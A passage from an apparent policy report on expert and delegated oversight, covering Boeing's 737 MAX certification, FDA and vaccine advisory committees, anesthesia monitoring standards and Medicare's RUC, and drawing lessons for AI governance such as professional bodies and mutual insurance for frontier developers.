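The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017. One flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines, placed differently on the wing, made the airplane less stable in certain conditions.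 MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the airplane meets the air, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same failure on the same airplane. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told them which switches would cut power to the control that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked. By contrast, word of the United crew's near miss in 1974 had reached the rest of its own airline.

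### What engineers knew about MCAS

In 2013, Boeing staff discussed whether to present MCAS as a new function. They expected this would bring more certification work and pilot training, and they decided to describe it as part of the airplane's speed trim system, which adjusts the tail automatically. An authorized representative agreed, and the House committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA.

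An internal document from March 2016 mentions a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to.

In June 2016, Boeing engineers, including an authorized representative, asked what would happen if a sensor fed MCAS bad data and whether pilots would struggle if the software kept activating. Both problems later occurred in the two crashes. Colleagues had dismissed the concerns or not looked into them properly, and the representative had not passed them on to the FAA.

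Boeing redesigned MCAS that year and gave it more power to move the nose, but did not repeat several tests it had run on the earlier version. It never classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. FAA officials received differing, incomplete descriptions of the system. The House committee cites the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who found that the FAA did not have a full picture of how MCAS worked until January 2019, three months after the first crash and almost two years after it had certified the airplane.

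The FAA might not have stopped the MAX even if it had known everything Boeing's engineers knew. In early 2019, when FAA staff had full information about MCAS, they drafted a review that found Boeing had complied with the regulations. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second airplane crashed. The design relied on one sensor and on pilots reacting within seconds, yet it had apparently broken no rule, so some of what the engineers knew would have been useful mainly for changing the rules.

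### Pressure on the people in the middle

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees in its delegated program, and more than 520 took part. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure, and four out of five of those had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's representative and Boeing's technical expert. The House committee learned of the survey from a whistleblower.

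Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, but people can know the procedure and still think it unsafe to use. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a finding, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But delegation depends on representatives who feel free to disagree with their employer, and a large minority did not feel free to do so.

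Boeing staff outside the delegated program also had little success when they raised concerns. Engineers proposed synthetic airspeed, a system that can replace a faulty sensor reading with a calculated one, for the MAX three times. Managers rejected it over cost and pilot training, according to an engineer's internal complaint. In June 2018, Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 program that exhausted workers were bypassing procedures, and asked him to halt the line temporarily. Pierson waited more than five weeks for a meeting, and Boeing kept increasing production. He retired early that August.

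Pierson later approached the FAA, which interviewed him only after five months and pressure from members of Congress. He gave the agency a list of colleagues to talk to, but six months after his interview it had still not contacted the first person on the list. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. His case matters because he went directly to the regulator, and still nobody there had a firm duty to respond to him.

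Several of the FAA's own specialists told the committee that FAA managers had overruled their safety findings on Boeing designs at the company's request. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report them.

The House committee called this regulatory capture. The overruling of the specialists fits Wei and colleagues' definition well, because the company's influence changed decisions that experts had made on safety grounds. The MCAS case is closer to what von Knebel means by information capture. Boeing controlled which facts reached the FAA, so no FAA official seems to have weighed the full facts and sided with the company before the MAX entered service.

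### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily do the delegated certification work itself. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that taking it all over would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency would also have to hire people who understand a new flight-control system as well as its designers do, and most such people work for the manufacturers. The FDA had a similar reason for its summary reports.

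The MCAS record supports part of this argument. Delegation put knowledgeable people where they could spot problems, and one of them raised the fatal weakness more than two years before the first crash. An FAA engineer working from Boeing's documents might well have missed it. The process failed at the next step, when the representative did not take the concern to the FAA after colleagues disagreed.

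An agency that delegates technical work for years also loses people who can judge the findings it receives, which the staffing argument leaves out. The House committee concluded that excessive delegation to Boeing had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee the company, and 43 percent of the staff in the FAA survey thought the agency delegated too much. Delegation is therefore easiest to justify for routine findings on familiar parts, where errors are easier to catch, and hardest to justify for a new system that can override the pilot, where the regulator most needs its own view.

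### The 2020 law and what followed

Congress kept delegation but tried to repair the link between the FAA and the company employees who act for it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve each employee the company selects to act for the agency, and assign them FAA advisers. The Act prohibits supervisors from interfering with these employees' work and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

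Each of these provisions addresses something that happened with MCAS. The disclosure duty may matter most, because it does not depend on an individual's courage. Under the old rules, a representative who took the simulator result to the FAA would have been volunteering information the company was entitled to withhold.

The Act also called for a panel of outside experts to review the safety culture of companies with delegated powers. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, seven weeks after the cover over an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The experts had not been asked to investigate that accident, and most of their work predated it. They found that what senior managers believed about safety at Boeing did not match what employees experienced. Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit so that managers had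 fewer chances to interfere with representatives, but the experts concluded that managers could still retaliate, for instance through salaries and the ranking that decides who is laid off first.

The missing bolts were a production fault of the kind Pierson had warned about, and certifying a design does not prevent those. Before delivery, someone must also confirm that each airplane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took that job back from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of the job, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. A few months earlier, it had renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years. Boeing's representatives now have FAA advisers and a law against interference, but Boeing still pays them.

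## Expert committees on medicines and vaccines

Unlike Boeing's representatives, who had to judge their own employer's airplane, the outside experts on an FDA advisory committee work for neither the agency nor the company. The FDA may call a committee when it faces a hard decision about a medicine. The members hear the evidence, question both sides in public and usually vote, but the agency makes the final decision. Governments also consult expert bodies on AI, such as the EU's scientific panel and the US president's science advisers, but the medical committees have a much longer record.

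### From briefing document to vote

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets the rules for such groups across the US government. An agency must give each committee a written charter, choose members with a fair balance of viewpoints, announce meetings in advance and, with few exceptions, hold them in public. The agency or its parent department appoints the members. The FDA's committees include doctors, researchers, statisticians, and patient and consumer representatives, according to a September 2026 FDA recruitment notice.

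A July 2026 committee meeting on RP1, a treatment that doctors inject into melanoma tumors, followed the usual steps. The FDA had already rejected RP1 twice. Every patient in the trial run by its maker, Replimune, had also received nivolumab, an approved cancer drug, so the agency could not tell which of the two had shrunk the tumors. Before a meeting, the agency and the company each set out their reading of the data in a briefing document. Replimune reported that tumors had responded in 33.6 percent of patients, while the FDA's stricter analysis gave 15.7 percent. The agency also writes the questions the committee answers. According to *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026), the main question in this case was whether the lower figure would still be meaningful for patients.

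Patients and caregivers then described the disease during the public comment period. The committee voted 10 to 3 in favor of RP1. Rao attributes the result largely to the severity of the disease, the shortage of other treatments and a randomized trial already under way. A week later the FDA approved RP1, with a response rate of 24.2 percent on the label.

Members had largely accepted the FDA's criticisms of the trial. They disagreed with the agency about how much uncertainty to accept when patients have few options left, and doctors who treat such patients may judge that better than reviewers can. Severity alone did not decide the committee's votes, though. The day before, it had voted 9 to 3 that the evidence was too weak for deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Members noticed that the result depended on how the company had handled the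 data from a few patients.

The FDA controls much of this process, including whether to call a committee and who fills its empty seats. The committee that heard both cases had only four standing members that month, and BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* reports that the agency could wait until two days before the meetings to name all the participants.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

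A 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues in *The Milbank Quarterly* compared the votes of FDA advisory committees with the agency's decisions. Brennan (2019) reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that the FDA held 759 committee meetings between 2008 and 2015, of which 404 included a vote, and that the study examined 376 of these. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, the agency went against the committee 22 percent of the time, and less often when members agreed with one another. The FDA was stricter than its experts in three-quarters of the disagreements and more lenient in one-quarter, or about 20 decisions in eight years.

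In a later, less reassuring study, Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the FDA agreed with 97 percent of "yes" votes but only 67 percent of "no" votes, so when it overruled its experts, they had usually been more cautious than the agency. The two studies may differ because Zhang and colleagues included questions about the safety of drugs already on sale, where disagreement was more common. The agency may also later approve a drug that it first turned down after a "yes" vote. Neither study can show whether the agency or its experts were right.

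*FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), covers an analysis of 482 new drugs and biologics, of which 114 went to an advisory committee before approval. The share reviewed by a committee fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021. Ten of the 114 had received a negative vote.

### Financial ties and waivers

The doctors who know a rare disease best have often run trials for the companies that make drugs for it. US law generally bars members of FDA advisory committees from matters that affect their own finances, and they must disclose their interests to the agency. The FDA can grant a waiver if it decides its need for someone's expertise outweighs the conflict of interest. Congress limited the number of waivers in 2007 and lifted the limit in 2012.

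Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) tested whether members' financial ties affect their votes. The study covered 15 years, about 380 meetings, 1,379 members and almost 16,000 votes. Compared with members who had no ties, those whose only tie was to the company seeking approval had about one and a half times the odds of voting in its favor, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

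People who advise several companies may have less reason to please any one of them, or they may be the specialists everyone wants to hire. The data can't separate these explanations. Some members may also have taken a company's money because they already believed in its drug. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts. With a broader measure the link was negative, and members' expertise explained their votes better than money did.

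For AI, this suggests that an engineer who has tested agents for several developers could be a safer adviser than one who has worked for a single company. A ban on all industry ties would exclude both. The finding may not apply to AI, because the evidence comes from drug committees, where members must disclose their interests and many companies compete for the same experts.

Conflict-of-interest rules are also weaker for other meeting participants. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who later ran the FDA center responsible for vaccines and gene therapies, notes with a coauthor that patient and consumer representatives do not have to disclose conflicts. In October 2026 a study found that these representatives often had links to advocacy groups with drug-company funding, and at some meetings more than half of them did, according to RAPS's *Study*. Prasad and a colleague also studied public speakers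 at cancer-drug meetings from 2009 to 2014. Of the 103 speakers they could identify, 31 reported financial ties to the company seeking approval. Their testimony may still be true, and the RP1 meeting showed that it can be persuasive.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known disagreement with an expert committee concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. After adding later data, the company reported that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial, but the other trial still showed no benefit.

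On November 6, 2020, the FDA asked its committee whether, given all the evidence, the positive trial could count as the main proof that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA and Biogen had jointly written a largely favorable briefing document, although the agency's statistician disagreed with it.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used accelerated approval, which allows approval based on a drug's effect on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The measure was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The approval depended on whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients, but the FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that, and the committee had spent its meeting on a different question.

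Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, the neurologist David Knopman, was a public critic of the evidence, but the conflict-of-interest rule had kept him from voting in November because he had worked on one of the trials. A congressional investigation later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had failed to document some of their contacts. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

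This comes close to capture as Wei and colleagues define it, although some of the pressure came from patients desperate for a treatment. The committee did not prevent the approval, but it put independent specialists' views of the evidence on the public record seven months before the FDA acted, which made the decision much harder to present as routine.

### The FDA's move away from committee meetings

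In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said the agency wanted to stop asking committees to vote on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he thought the meetings took a tremendous amount of work for both the company and the agency, and were mainly useful for letting the public see how the FDA worked. He also thought they were redundant because the agency had just begun to publish the letters in which it tells companies why it is turning down their products. Committees could then focus on general questions, such as what a trial in Duchenne muscular dystrophy should measure.

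The point about general questions has some merit, since one answer can improve many trials. The argument from the letters is weak. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, pointed out that the agency writes a letter to explain a decision it has already made, while it holds a meeting to get advice beforehand. The letters also cover only products that the FDA turns down, so the public would have learned nothing from them about aducanumab, which the agency approved.

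Robert Califf, the former FDA head, said that staff find it extremely useful to hear from other experts before they decide. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist, said that outsiders may ask something that neither the agency nor the company has thought of. Even the drug industry's trade association called the committees an important resource. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, suggested that the agency wanted to consolidate power and avoid answering to outside experts or the public.

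The FDA had held seven committee meetings since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, against 22 in the same period a year earlier. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, had assembled panels outside the committee system. One considered the warning label on hormone replacement therapy, which Makary wanted to remove. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group and attended, said that he had packed the panel with people who agreed with him and that the public had no chance to comment on the materials. In 2022, before joining the government, Makary had attacked the FDA for approving COVID boosters for teenagers without consulting its vaccine committee. He also limited drug-company employees' service on the committees to cases where the law requires it. This is a reasonable precaution against industry influence, but it does not stop a commissioner from picking a panel himself.

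Tidmarsh later retreated from his remarks, according to *The FDA's emerging aversion to advisory committees* (Fattorini, 2025), and resigned that November. After Makary left in May 2026, his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, brought back meetings on individual drugs, including the one on RP1. In September the FDA began a national search for new members. Diamantas has since resigned too, and on December 1 the administration named Sara Brenner, an adviser to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as the next acting head, according to *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner* (Scripps News, 2026). In less than two years the FDA nearly stopped holding these meetings and then revived them, with no change in the law.

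A formal committee can also reach the result its political leaders want. In July 2026 FDA advisers narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, small protein-like molecules that pharmacies would mix to order. The vote on two of them was 8 to 6 with one abstention. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) called the vote a victory for Kennedy's agenda and noted the lack of substantive evidence that the products were safe or effective. Before the meeting, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest.

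### A vaccine committee without members

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. Its working groups review the evidence, the full committee discusses it in public and votes, and the CDC director decides whether to adopt the recommendation. Adopted recommendations affect what insurers cover. ACIP also decides which vaccines a federal program provides free to children whose families cannot pay.

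Kennedy, a longtime anti-vaccine activist, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would not alter the committee. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members at once. He said they had conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines, in effect accusing them of capture by industry.

CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, from an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, reports that the replacement members of ACIP included people who had cast doubt on vaccine safety. In December 2025 the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B shot. Kevin Ault, a former member, said it had focused on one study that supported Kennedy's view and passed over dozens of others. In January 2026 the CDC bypassed ACIP and cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from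 17 to 11, according to *Issues a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a post by AzPHA, Arizona's public health association.

Conflict-of-interest rules could not have stopped any of this. They cover whether a member would gain financially from a decision, and a person can hold firm views on vaccines without owning any shares. The National Academies, in *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, treat this "intellectual bias" as separate from financial conflicts. The rules for members also don't apply to the official who appoints them. CIDRAP notes that Kennedy had earned millions of dollars working with lawyers who were suing a vaccine manufacturer.

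The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued under the 1972 Act. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had probably violated the Act's requirement of balance and had chosen people who appeared "distinctly unqualified". Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving, suspended the new committee's votes and restored the earlier childhood vaccine schedule.

The ruling stopped the new committee's advice but also left the country without a working vaccine committee. ACIP canceled its next two meetings. The government appealed only the block on the 13 appointees, not the parts of the order about the schedule and the votes. It told the appeals court that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee while a judge might also strike down his next choices. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some of the appeals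 judges also had doubts about the block at a hearing in October. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained why the law authorized it.

In June the government also rewrote ACIP's charter. A spokeswoman said the new text clarified the committee's role and preserved its mission. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) reports that the charter narrows the committee's part in recommending vaccines. The article appeared in IDSA Reporter, the magazine of an infectious-disease society that joined the lawsuit. Richard Hughes, the pediatricians' lawyer, called the new charter an attempt to make things look better on paper.

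Rochelle Walensky, a professor of medicine at Harvard and former CDC director, listed several pending decisions, including an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak and updated advice on winter vaccines. Professional societies have published their own recommendations, but Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called these a "Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace ACIP. The societies also have no power over the federal program for children. The government is accepting nominations for new members until December 31, 2026.

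Kennedy's defenders could fairly argue that elected governments are supposed to control appointments, and that a committee that chose its own successors would be accountable to nobody. The 1972 Act leaves the choice with officials for that reason. But it gives members no fixed protection against dismissal, and its balance requirement took nine months and a lawsuit to enforce. A committee whose members served staggered terms and could be removed only for misconduct would be harder to replace in a day, but also slower to correct if it really had fallen under industry's influence.

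### What a vote in public reveals

When an agency ignores private advice, there is little public evidence that it did so. Outsiders learned of the doubts inside Boeing about MCAS only after two crashes. By contrast, the FDA advisory committee's objection to aducanumab was public on the day of the vote, so anyone could compare it with the drug's approval seven months later and ask the FDA for an explanation.

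Public meetings can expose a poor committee as well as a poor decision. Ault could criticize the hepatitis B vote because the new members had discussed their evidence in public, and Murphy had specific votes to suspend. If Kennedy had taken the same advice from them privately, there might have been no votes to challenge.

But a vote count alone can mislead. The ten-to-three vote for RP1 looks like a rejection of the FDA's analysis, even though the members mostly agreed with that analysis and drew a different conclusion. Califf once suggested that committees might do better to deliberate without voting, which would force people to read the discussion. Without a vote, though, an agency could more easily describe the discussion in its own terms. Nobody could plausibly have described the aducanumab vote, ten against and none in favor, as support.

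## Professional bodies: anesthesia standards and doctors' pay

A professional body is an association of practitioners that sets standards for its own field. It chooses its own people, whereas officials choose the members of the FDA's committees. Governments often adopt a professional body's advice because nobody else knows the work as well. American medicine has two very different examples. In the 1980s, anesthesiologists wrote strict rules for their own work after studying accidents that had led to lawsuits. Since 1991, a committee of doctors has advised Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, on what each service doctors provide is worth.

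### Learning from closed claims

A patient under anesthesia often depends on a machine to breathe. If the oxygen fails and nobody notices, brain damage can follow within minutes. By the early 1980s, lawsuits had made malpractice insurance hard to get and expensive for anesthesiologists, with premiums around $41,000 in 2015 dollars.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) and the University of Washington started the Closed Claims Project in 1984 to study malpractice claims that insurers had closed. As Ward explained in *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986), a practicing anesthesiologist read each file and extracted the data. The files came from doctor-owned insurers and one commercial insurer.

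NASA learns of a pilot's mistake only if somebody reports it. Here the patient or the family started the record by suing, so it did not depend on the doctor admitting a mistake. Because the claim was over, a frank review of the file could no longer damage the doctor's defense.

The files did not show how often accidents happened, since many injured patients never sue and nobody had counted the operations that went well. Payments were also a poor guide to who had made a mistake. *ASA Closed Claims Study Tallies 8 Publications*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), reports that in a study of 1,004 lawsuits, patients received a payment more than 40 percent of the time even when their doctors had given appropriate care. Anesthesiologists judged whether care was appropriate, so the profession was partly assessing its own work.

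### From Harvard's rules to national standards

Harvard's hospitals insured themselves against malpractice. According to APSF's *From the Literature*, their insurance body asked whether major anesthesia accidents were preventable, and a committee from the nine anesthesia departments reviewed past claims and incidents. The committee concluded that closer monitoring would help significantly and that the basic steps should be mandatory. The rules took effect in mid-1985. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) describes them as affordable and achievable in any hospital, and reports that the expected resistance did not occur.

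According to APSF, the ASA's committee drew on the Harvard insurer's files, cases from Washington State and the Closed Claims Project. The society's delegates approved national standards in October 1986, though APSF reports some initial concern. Eichhorn's *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* (1987) called them the ASA's first detailed specifications for the minute-to-minute conduct of anesthesia.

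The standards required a qualified person to stay with the patient throughout and to check oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature continually. The Los Angeles Times' *Constant Monitoring Required During Surgery* (1988) notes that every patient's heart trace also had to be displayed. According to OpenAnesthesia, in 1989 the ASA added the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Doctors may exceed the standards, which the ASA last amended in 2010 and reaffirmed in 2020.

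The ASA could not make law, but a doctor who ignored its standards would have had trouble defending a lawsuit. Some states, New Jersey among the first, later put monitoring requirements into their hospital regulations, adopting rules that practitioners had already written and used.

### Did the standards make patients safer?

The best-known figures come from Harvard. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a US government evidence review, reports that Eichhorn searched an insurer's records of more than a million operations between 1976 and 1988 and found 11 major accidents caused solely by anesthesia. Eight were preventable failures to supply oxygen or keep the patient breathing. Only one of the 11 happened after the standards were introduced.

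This evidence is weaker than it looks. The period after the standards made up only about a quarter of the total, so two or three accidents would have been expected even if nothing had changed. Eichhorn was also the lead author of the Harvard standards.

Trials of pulse oximetry have not shown fewer deaths either. The largest, a Danish-led trial that Moller and colleagues published in 1993, randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to monitoring with or without an oximeter. Staff with oximeters noticed low oxygen far more often, but deaths and overall complications did not differ significantly. This is evidence against oximeters preventing many ordinary complications, but the trial was too small to show whether they prevent disasters. At Harvard's rate of 11 accidents per million operations, a group of that size would be expected to have fewer than one. Detecting a halving of such rare events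 would require millions of patients.

Claims became less severe in the 1990s, when fewer involved death, brain damage or breathing mishaps and insurers paid out less often, according to APSF (2001). But Cheney, who had led the Closed Claims Project, reported with colleagues in 2006 that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had been falling since 1975, and that the decline seemed unrelated to the new monitors. Anesthesia became safer, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the standards. They were still reasonable to adopt, because they were cheap and addressed a cause of death that was clear from the claim files.

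### The committee that values doctors' work

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets prices for about 7,000 services. It estimates the doctor's work, the practice's expenses and the cost of malpractice insurance for each service in relative units. It adjusts these for local costs, adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount. That amount is normally $33.40 in 2026, so a service worth 10 units is priced at $334 before the local adjustment.

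The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organization, created the Relative Value Scale Update Committee (RUC) in 1991 to advise on these units. *Medicare Physician Payment Rates* (2015), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gives the fullest account of how the committee works. In 2015, 25 of its 31 members represented specialty societies, such as those for cardiology and family medicine. The others included representatives of the AMA, osteopathic doctors and other health professions, but no seat was reserved for patients or those who pay for care.

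When a service comes up for review, the societies whose members perform it survey a random sample of those members. Each respondent estimates how long the service takes, compares its difficulty with that of another service from a list of 10 to 20, and proposes a value for the work. The society turns the answers into a recommendation and defends it before the RUC, which needs a two-thirds majority to send it to CMS. Outsiders may attend RUC meetings if the chair approves and they sign a confidentiality agreement. The RUC publishes vote totals but not how each member voted.

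GAO found that the surveys for 2015 had a median response rate of 2.2 percent and a median of 52 respondents. Twenty-three of the 231 surveys had fewer than 30 respondents, and most surveys included at least one respondent who had not performed the service in the past year. Respondents knew that a higher estimate could mean higher pay. One RUC member told GAO that the societies' recommendations were most likely inflated.

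A serious argument for the RUC is that its members have a reason to challenge one another, because Medicare's budget for doctors is largely fixed and a raise for one service generally reduces payment for the rest. RUC staff said the committee often recommended a value at or below the 25th percentile of the survey answers. But members judge a service by comparing it with others they have already valued, so an old mistake can carry over into new values. The RAND Corporation, working for CMS, estimated surgical times from existing databases and typically got shorter times than CMS was using.

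### How far Medicare followed the committee

Between 2011 and 2015, CMS accepted 69 percent of the RUC's recommendations on work values. This figure understates the committee's influence, since officials told GAO that they rarely set a value without hearing from the RUC first. The RUC also used its own screening criteria to pick out 80 percent of the possibly mispriced services it reviewed. This resembles the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

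CMS was in a poor position to disagree with the RUC. It had fewer than 10 staff working on the values in 2014 and no comprehensive data of its own. When GAO asked for the paperwork behind two CMS reviews, CMS could not produce any. Anyone could nominate a service for review, but the public nominated none for 2014 and two for 2015. In 2006 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended an independent panel to check the RUC's work. CMS officials told GAO that choosing the right mix of experts would be hard, and that a panel with doctors on it would probably duplicate the RUC.

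CMS eventually bypassed the surveys. From January 2026, it cut the work values of most services by 2.5 percent, assuming that doctors get faster at procedures over time. It based this "efficiency adjustment" on five years of productivity figures from an index of medical costs and plans to repeat it every three years. SGO, a society of gynecologic cancer specialists, reports that CMS cited the RUC surveys' low response rates and apparent failure to capture time savings. In a fact sheet quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025), CMS also cited respondents' "inherent conflicts of interest".

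The cut covers 91 percent of services and lowers overall payment for most specialties by about 1 percent, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025). CMS exempted new services and those priced by time, such as office visits, so the cut mostly doesn't affect family doctors and psychiatrists.

The AMA opposes the cut and wants CMS to review services individually, using practicing doctors as "an indispensable source of survey information". The AMA has a point, because a general productivity index cannot show whether a particular operation has become quicker. CMS even applied the cut to services that doctors had been surveyed about in the past year. But individual reviews would rely largely on the surveys that CMS distrusts.

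CMS still relies on the RUC, and in the same 2026 rule it accepted 91 percent of the committee's recommendations on individual services, a higher share than in the years GAO studied. It refused to use a separate AMA survey of practice costs, partly because only 6.8 percent of practices had responded. In November 2026 CMS made another change that affects many services at once. From 2027, when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, it will pay 20 percent less for the cheaper of the two.

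### Who pays for a bad standard

The doctors in both bodies had money at stake. The RUC bars members from voting on services in which they have a direct financial interest. Like the FDA's conflict rules, this rule does not remove wider financial interests, such as a surgeon's interest in the price of surgery.

Anesthesiologists gained from getting their standards right. Weak standards would have hurt patients most, but the doctors would also have kept paying for the lawsuits through their premiums. If the RUC values a service too highly, the doctors who perform it earn more. Other doctors lose a little, and so do patients and private insurers, because many insurers base their fees on Medicare's.

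The two bodies also used different kinds of evidence. The ASA's reviewers were members of the profession, but they read about events that patients, lawyers and insurers had documented. The RUC asks doctors for estimates, and CMS has little to compare them with for many services. A regulator considering a professional body's advice could ask whether the body's members lose money when the advice is wrong, and whether any of the evidence comes from outside the profession.

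### Does AI have a professional body?

AI has many associations, but none has the American Society of Anesthesiologists' combination of expertise, accident records and influence over its members. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, publishes a code of ethics and comments on legislation. The engineering society IEEE writes technical standards through committees of volunteers. AI engineers can join both, but they can work at a frontier developer without joining either, and a member expelled for misconduct could keep the job. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because few people took it.

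Security certification bodies have slightly more power. ISC2, for example, certifies security professionals who pass an exam and have enough experience, and it can revoke the certificate of anyone who breaks its code of ethics. That matters where employers require the certificate. But it is evidence of a person's knowledge, not of the safety of any AI agent they build.

The Frontier Model Forum is closest to the systems that worry regulators most. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes papers on testing advanced models and managing their risks, and it supports safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. An engineer might find it easier to report a failure there than to a regulator.

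The Forum's members are companies, so individual engineers have no vote and cannot use it to bypass their employers. A company that ignores its advice does not face higher insurance premiums as a result. The Forum is useful for spreading knowledge between developers, but as an adviser to government it would resemble the RUC more than the ASA.

### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose putting frontier developers' money at stake through a mutual insurer owned by the developers it insures. The insurer would enforce safety standards, organize peer review of incidents and pool money for safety research. They start from doubts about lawsuits, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation. The Closed Claims Project suggests that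 experts can still learn a good deal from settled cases if they get to read the files.

Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752, and it encouraged people to build in brick, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that an insurer might promote fire-resistant building when homeowners would not, because a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbors and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of that protection.

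Insurers' preferred standards can also become law, much as the ASA's did. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, state and local governments almost always adopt model codes because insurers grade how rigorously each community enforces them and base prices on those grades.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. American reactor operators must help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. Reddy argues that this is partly why operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar system for AI, with compulsory insurance against events that cause, or "easily could have caused", catastrophic losses.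 A related proposal in Lawfare would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay.

Insurance is attractive mainly because the insurer loses money if the developer's safety claims are false. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* contrasts this with a plan to let developers hire private verifiers, who would have nothing at stake. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates cars and want its ratings to be accurate.

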